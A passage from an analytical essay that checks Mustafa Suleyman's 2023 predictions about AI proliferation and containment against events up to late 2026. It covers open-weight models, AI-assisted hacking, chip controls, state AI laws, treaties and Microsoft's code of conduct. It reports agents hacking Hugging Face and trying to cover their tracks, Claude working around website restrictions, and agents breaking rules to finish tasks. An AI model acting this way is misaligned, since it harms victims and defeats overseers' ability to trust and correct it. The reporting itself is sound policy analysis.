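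By Suleyman's measure, the danger is still far off. His range starts at 100 times the frontier of 2023, or about 2 × 10^27 operations, and Kimi K2.5 used roughly 1/360 of that. A compute limit can catch the first company to reach a new level of ability, because going first usually takes the most compute. It often misses the companies that get there later with better methods, which are the ones publishing their weights.

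### Evidence of harm

The best evidence so far comes from hacking. In September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing.

That changed within two months. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had taken up software that security teams designed to test their own defenses by having AI agents probe a network. The NCSC said these attacks had become cheaper largely because the software was easy to get and worked with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European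 Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So far, the agents have also been noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC had predicted much the same in an assessment, expecting AI to increase the volume and impact of familiar attacks up to 2027.

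This supports Suleyman only in part. Cheap models are helping more people attack more targets, as he expected, but nobody has gained anything like the power of a state. Open models and resellers of closed ones have both contributed to these attacks, and the NCSC didn't say how much each contributed.

Other tests suggest that the attacks may not stay ordinary for long. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before most users receive the update, and it can show an attacker where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on December 1 the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test. Up to July,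 the strongest models in AISI's tests had always been closed. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities around the middle of 2027.

Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, thinks governments are neglecting this danger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he said American officials had a full answer about how to stay ahead of China but "zero to say" about criminals getting the same models. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared in April 2026 and is very good at hacking. He guessed that Chinese companies were 8 to 15 months behind, so an equally capable open model would arrive between December 2026 and July 2027.

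The argument about biological weapons rests on what models might be able to do. Suleyman told Wiblin that a model could coach someone through making a pathogen, including where to get tools and what to do when an experiment fails. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later, an open-weight Qwen model was at least as capable overall as Opus 4 by Epoch AI's scores, and no company can enforce protections on a copy running on a private computer. However, a good overall score doesn't prove skill in biology, and an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical experience. The danger is serious enough to prepare for, but it is much less certain than the rise in hacking.

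### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

Suleyman thought developers could reduce these risks even in models they publish. He made two claims about this to Wiblin. The first, that removing the safety training from an open model would be "pretty hard" and take significant expertise, has held up poorly. AISI now says that people with access to the weights can often undo such training easily, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests.

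His second claim was that developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and that adding it later would be hard, though he was "not 100% sure". This is more plausible than his first claim. Training a model to refuse a question may not remove the answer from the model. If the relevant material was left out of training, someone who wanted the answer would have to gather that material and either train the model on it or supply it with the question.

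Moonshot has now tried something like this with one of the strongest open models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. That is encouraging, but hacking is a difficult place to start, because Moonshot also advertises K3.1 Pro as a rival to the best American models at coding, and a model that is good at finding bugs to fix will be fairly good at finding bugs to exploit. Knowledge about making pathogens is easier to separate from what ordinary users need, so the method is more likely to work there. Outside testers will have to judge how well it worked for Moonshot.

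### The case for publishing anyway

Open models have advantages, and AISI lists several alongside its warnings. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending data to anyone. Users can adapt it to their work, and its developer can't change or withdraw it once they depend on it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Suleyman told Wiblin that letting people experiment with open models was the easiest way to persuade them that AI mattered, because they could see its abilities and limits for themselves.

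Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. He is probably right about hospitals, at least until they can install fixes much faster.

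The argument about power is harder for Suleyman to answer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, says closed models let a few companies and countries monopolize the benefits of AI, while open ones give poorer countries affordable tools. Xinhua has an obvious interest in saying this, just as Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, has an interest in warning that a world dominated by open ones could become "a dystopian hellscape". But Xinhua's interest doesn't make the worry about monopoly wrong, and Suleyman shares it. He told Wiblin that the misuse of centralized power and the chaos he feared from proliferation were "equally bad". Restricting open models would leave the strongest AI with a few large companies, and he didn't explain how to weigh that danger against the danger of proliferation.

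## Forecast three: states would struggle to contain AI

Suleyman doubted that states could contain AI, in his sense of being able to limit it or shut it down, but he wanted them to try. *The Coming Wave* ends with an agenda of ten steps:

1. Run an Apollo program for technical safety research.
2. Audit AI models for dangerous capabilities.
3. Use choke points in the supply of hardware to buy time.
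4. Bring critics in to help build the technology.
5. Give AI companies goals other than profit.
6. Teach governments enough about AI to regulate it sensibly.
7. Sign treaties against the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.
8. Build a culture in which AI companies admit failures openly.
9. Build a public movement that can demand controls.
10. Treat delay as temporary, and work toward a new and fairly stable balance.

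Chip controls, audits and treaties depend most on governments, and they are also the easiest steps to check three years later.

### Chips as a choke point

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. With so few suppliers, a government can restrict chips far more easily than software.

The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could still sell there. Suleyman told Wiblin that the controls were "a declaration of economic war" but probably slowed China by only 30% to 50%, because companies could link H800s together and buy 50% more of them. The two figures roughly agree, since a company needs 1.5 times as many chips if each does a third less useful work. If each did 50% less, the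 company would need twice as many, which is expensive but possible for a large company.

He expected much more from denying China the next generation of chips. By his estimate, each generation gives two to three times as much computing per dollar, so a country one generation behind pays two to three times as much for the same training run, and a country two generations behind pays four to nine times as much.

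In October 2023, six weeks after the interview, Washington tightened the rules and banned the H800 as well. It also kept Nvidia from selling its next generation of chips, Blackwell, to China. Policy then became erratic. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 rules, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, if the US government got 25% of the revenue, but Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Suleyman had also predicted that China would retaliate further, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, which it suspended weeks later in a trade truce.

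Chinese developers kept up better than Suleyman expected. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. That reduction is enough to offset even the ninefold penalty for being two chip generations behind. By late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the American frontier.

This doesn't prove that the controls failed, since nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money. The controls may also limit the number of customers a company can serve more than the quality of the models it can train. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after it unveiled Kimi K3 is consistent with this, though any popular product can have that problem.

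If that is right, the controls would slow China's AI industry but also encourage the proliferation that Suleyman feared more, because the same shortage gave Moonshot a reason to publish K3's weights.

### Audits and the law

Wiblin asked Suleyman which of the White House's voluntary commitments should become law. His first answer was "scale audits", which would require companies to disclose the size of their latest model. He also wanted rules against models that coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering.

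Suleyman was unsure who should do the auditing. He thought academic researchers might take what they learned to a competitor a couple of years later. He preferred security consultants, who already test companies' computer systems for weaknesses, because their business depends on keeping secrets and they could still state publicly whether a company met a standard. He had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency.

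The United States adopted a form of scale audit almost immediately. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His own AI safety order seeks only voluntary review of new models, according to an NPR headline listed by GeekWire. The country still has no binding federal regime for frontier models, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

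US states have passed AI laws anyway. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main ones. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) covers the delay in Europe.

| Law | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
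| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety duties for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Illinois comes closest to requiring the audits Suleyman wanted, but its audits start more than four years after he asked for them. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

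A second weakness is that SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A company that has trained even one model above that threshold must still publish a safety framework, but the law requires a report at each release only for models above it.

Despite the postponement, the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations, and must assess and reduce the serious risks it poses. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. That is close to what Suleyman means by containment, though the Commission can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

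#### What Klein thought Washington could do

Ezra Klein discussed many of the same policies in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), an interview with Wiblin released on July 24, before the book came out. He was not responding to Suleyman.

Klein liked audits in principle but told 80,000 Hours that he was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them properly. He worried about "audit-washing", where a model passes a weak inspection and everyone assumes it is safe. He also asked how an auditor could vouch for a model that keeps learning after its release. Illinois will face both problems in 2028.

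Klein thought a political campaign to slow AI would lose, but that Congress could slow it by demanding better products. It could require companies to explain how their models reach their answers, which none could do at the time, or make developers liable for harms they should reasonably have foreseen. He compared this liability to the law on microwaves, where the maker pays if the oven explodes but not if someone uses it as a club. He was more doubtful about licensing, since the public might see it as a government-protected monopoly for a few big companies.

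Klein warned that "policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress curves". He expected Congress to act only after something went badly wrong, and then to pick up whatever proposals were already available. A first test came in July 2026, when a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Five months later Congress had passed no law in response. Klein might say the damage was too small, since he expected the response to match the size of the disaster.

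### Treaties

Suleyman wanted treaties to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading, but no treaty yet limits how capable an AI model may be or who may publish it. Existing agreements are weaker or cover something else.

Suleyman had hoped that the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 would start turning the voluntary commitments into law. The summit produced a declaration signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and voluntary arrangements for governments to test models before release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt national security.

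Governments have also been slow to agree on limits for military AI. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't write this into a treaty. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed on November 21 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write them, and governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding.

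Sam Altman and others have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Klein gave several reasons to doubt it. Uranium is hard to get and hard to enrich, which makes nuclear programs easier to police, yet several countries have built bombs anyway. Hiroshima also showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, whereas AI might not look very dangerous until it is too late. And countries will want their own AI as their economies come to depend on it. Klein asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil built a powerful model for its own defense.

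Suleyman's comparison with uranium is his best point, and it has grown stronger since 2023. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but each year a country needs fewer of them to reach a given level of ability, and nobody can inspect every computer that holds a copy of an open-weight model.

Two steps of Suleyman's agenda also conflict. A treaty against proliferation would need China's participation, and he told Wiblin that people must learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with, naming China and the Taliban. But the chip controls he described as economic warfare make China less likely to trust an American proposal. The book's plan depends on both steps, and he doesn't explain how a government could impose the controls without making a treaty harder to reach.

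Narrower agreements have a better chance. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, Anthropic's Amodei proposed in September 2026 that democracies start with a deal that serves everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A treaty has banned biological weapons, however they are made, since 1975, but it has no inspectors, so a new agreement would be useful mainly if it added a way to check compliance.

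### Containment or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for resilience, rather than limits on access to AI, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. This means making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents and recovering from them, whoever has the technology. They say that drastic measures based on fears of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

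They argue that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so spam filters and careful banks have to do much of the protecting. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said power depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself, and that the environment "is something that we control". In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank event, he predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and says of catastrophic risks that there is work to do "but we're on track".

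Narayanan made the argument on October 9, 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Ten days earlier, Klein had interviewed Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who holds nearly the opposite view. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), Gates predicts catastrophic cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass job losses unless the government acts, and calls the idea of the industry regulating itself "insane".

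Gates had set out his proposals in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he wants international agreements to monitor and restrict extreme risks, and mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to design molecules for a pandemic. He said a few people with advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens.

The two men disagree mostly about how fast dangerous uses of AI will spread. If they spread over decades, hospitals, banks and governments can adapt as they have to earlier technologies, but if they spread within a year or two, many defenses will come too late. AI capabilities are clearly improving faster than a timetable of decades would suggest, but Narayanan is right that people and institutions take much longer to make use of them.

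For hacking, the evidence so far favors resilience, since good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC reported in November. Limiting American open models would gain little time, because Chinese ones follow within months. Installing fixes faster matters most, and it also helps against human hackers.

Gates has the better argument on biology. A bank can recover from a break-in, but a new pathogen could kill huge numbers of people before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. Even a delay of several months would help if governments used it to strengthen their defenses. Mandatory reviews would burden most developers very little, since few customers need help designing viruses. Reviews in one country can't stop a model released in another, so Gates also wants international agreements.

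### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman has worked at Microsoft, one of the companies that states would have to contain, for most of the time since his book came out. He became chief executive of Microsoft AI in March 2024. According to ITPro's *Who is Mustafa Suleyman?*, his job covers the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and he reports directly to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

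At first Suleyman couldn't build the largest models, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). He called the cap "a big limitation". The cap came from a private contract, but it stopped a powerful company from training beyond a set limit, as his book wanted governments to do. It ended when the two companies renegotiated their deal, and on November 6, 2025, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead.

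This was a striking change from 2023, when he told Wiblin that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been a huge distraction because it put off policymakers who might have listened to warnings about misuse. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) presented superintelligence as a goal and argued that the world wants a "humanist" version, powerful but deliberately limited, that always serves people. A month later he promised that Microsoft would stop development if its AI began to threaten humanity, a pledge that Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* calls unusually explicit.

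On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. If a model breaks the code while completing a task, Microsoft will count the task as a failure. Suleyman told Reuters that the company would take public comments for six weeks and then use the code to train its models.

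The shutdown rule is containment on a small scale, and counting violations as failures addresses the way current agents break rules to finish a job. But writing a rule is easier than getting a model to follow it. Anthropic's models have had a written constitution for years, and Claude still worked around restrictions on real websites in 2026.

The code also says that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Two days after publishing it, Suleyman criticized Anthropic for training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*). This probably matters for containment because people would hesitate to shut down a system they thought could suffer. That is a real practical concern, but it has no bearing on whether such a system could suffer.

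#### Slowing down

The draft came out during a wider argument about slowing AI development. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Amodei and Altman had called for a more careful pace. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

Suleyman called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot" and told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant telling responsible third parties how capable each company's models are. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, such as finding a neutral party and deciding what it would do. Anthropic overcame some of these obstacles within a month. On October 15, it announced that six METR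 staff had employee-like access and could publish reports that Anthropic couldn't veto, though the company could require narrow redactions.

AI executives say a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Trump dismissed the worries that weekend as exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". In his book, Suleyman imagined states that wanted to contain AI but lacked the power. Here, several leading companies were asking for limits, and the government best placed to help them didn't want to.

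#### The charge of inconsistency

In a 2023 interview, Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race he warned about, a question that applies even more to his work at Microsoft. Suleyman argued in the interview that safety work has to happen where people are building the technology. He said researchers without access to the latest models and plenty of computing power would always be a couple of years behind.

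Suleyman still says that careful people should build the most powerful systems, and still wants outsiders to check them. But he now leads a team whose goal includes AI that can keep improving itself, so he can no longer defend his work by saying he is staying away from the dangerous capabilities. His defense now depends on Microsoft being able to control such a system and being willing to stop if it can't.

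Suleyman deserves some credit for making that promise publicly, and Microsoft's code gives critics something definite to hold the company to. But a promise to stop when AI threatens humanity needs agreed criteria for when it does, and someone outside the company to judge whether they have been met. In 2023 he thought the law should provide that outside check, though for now the decision would rest largely with Microsoft.
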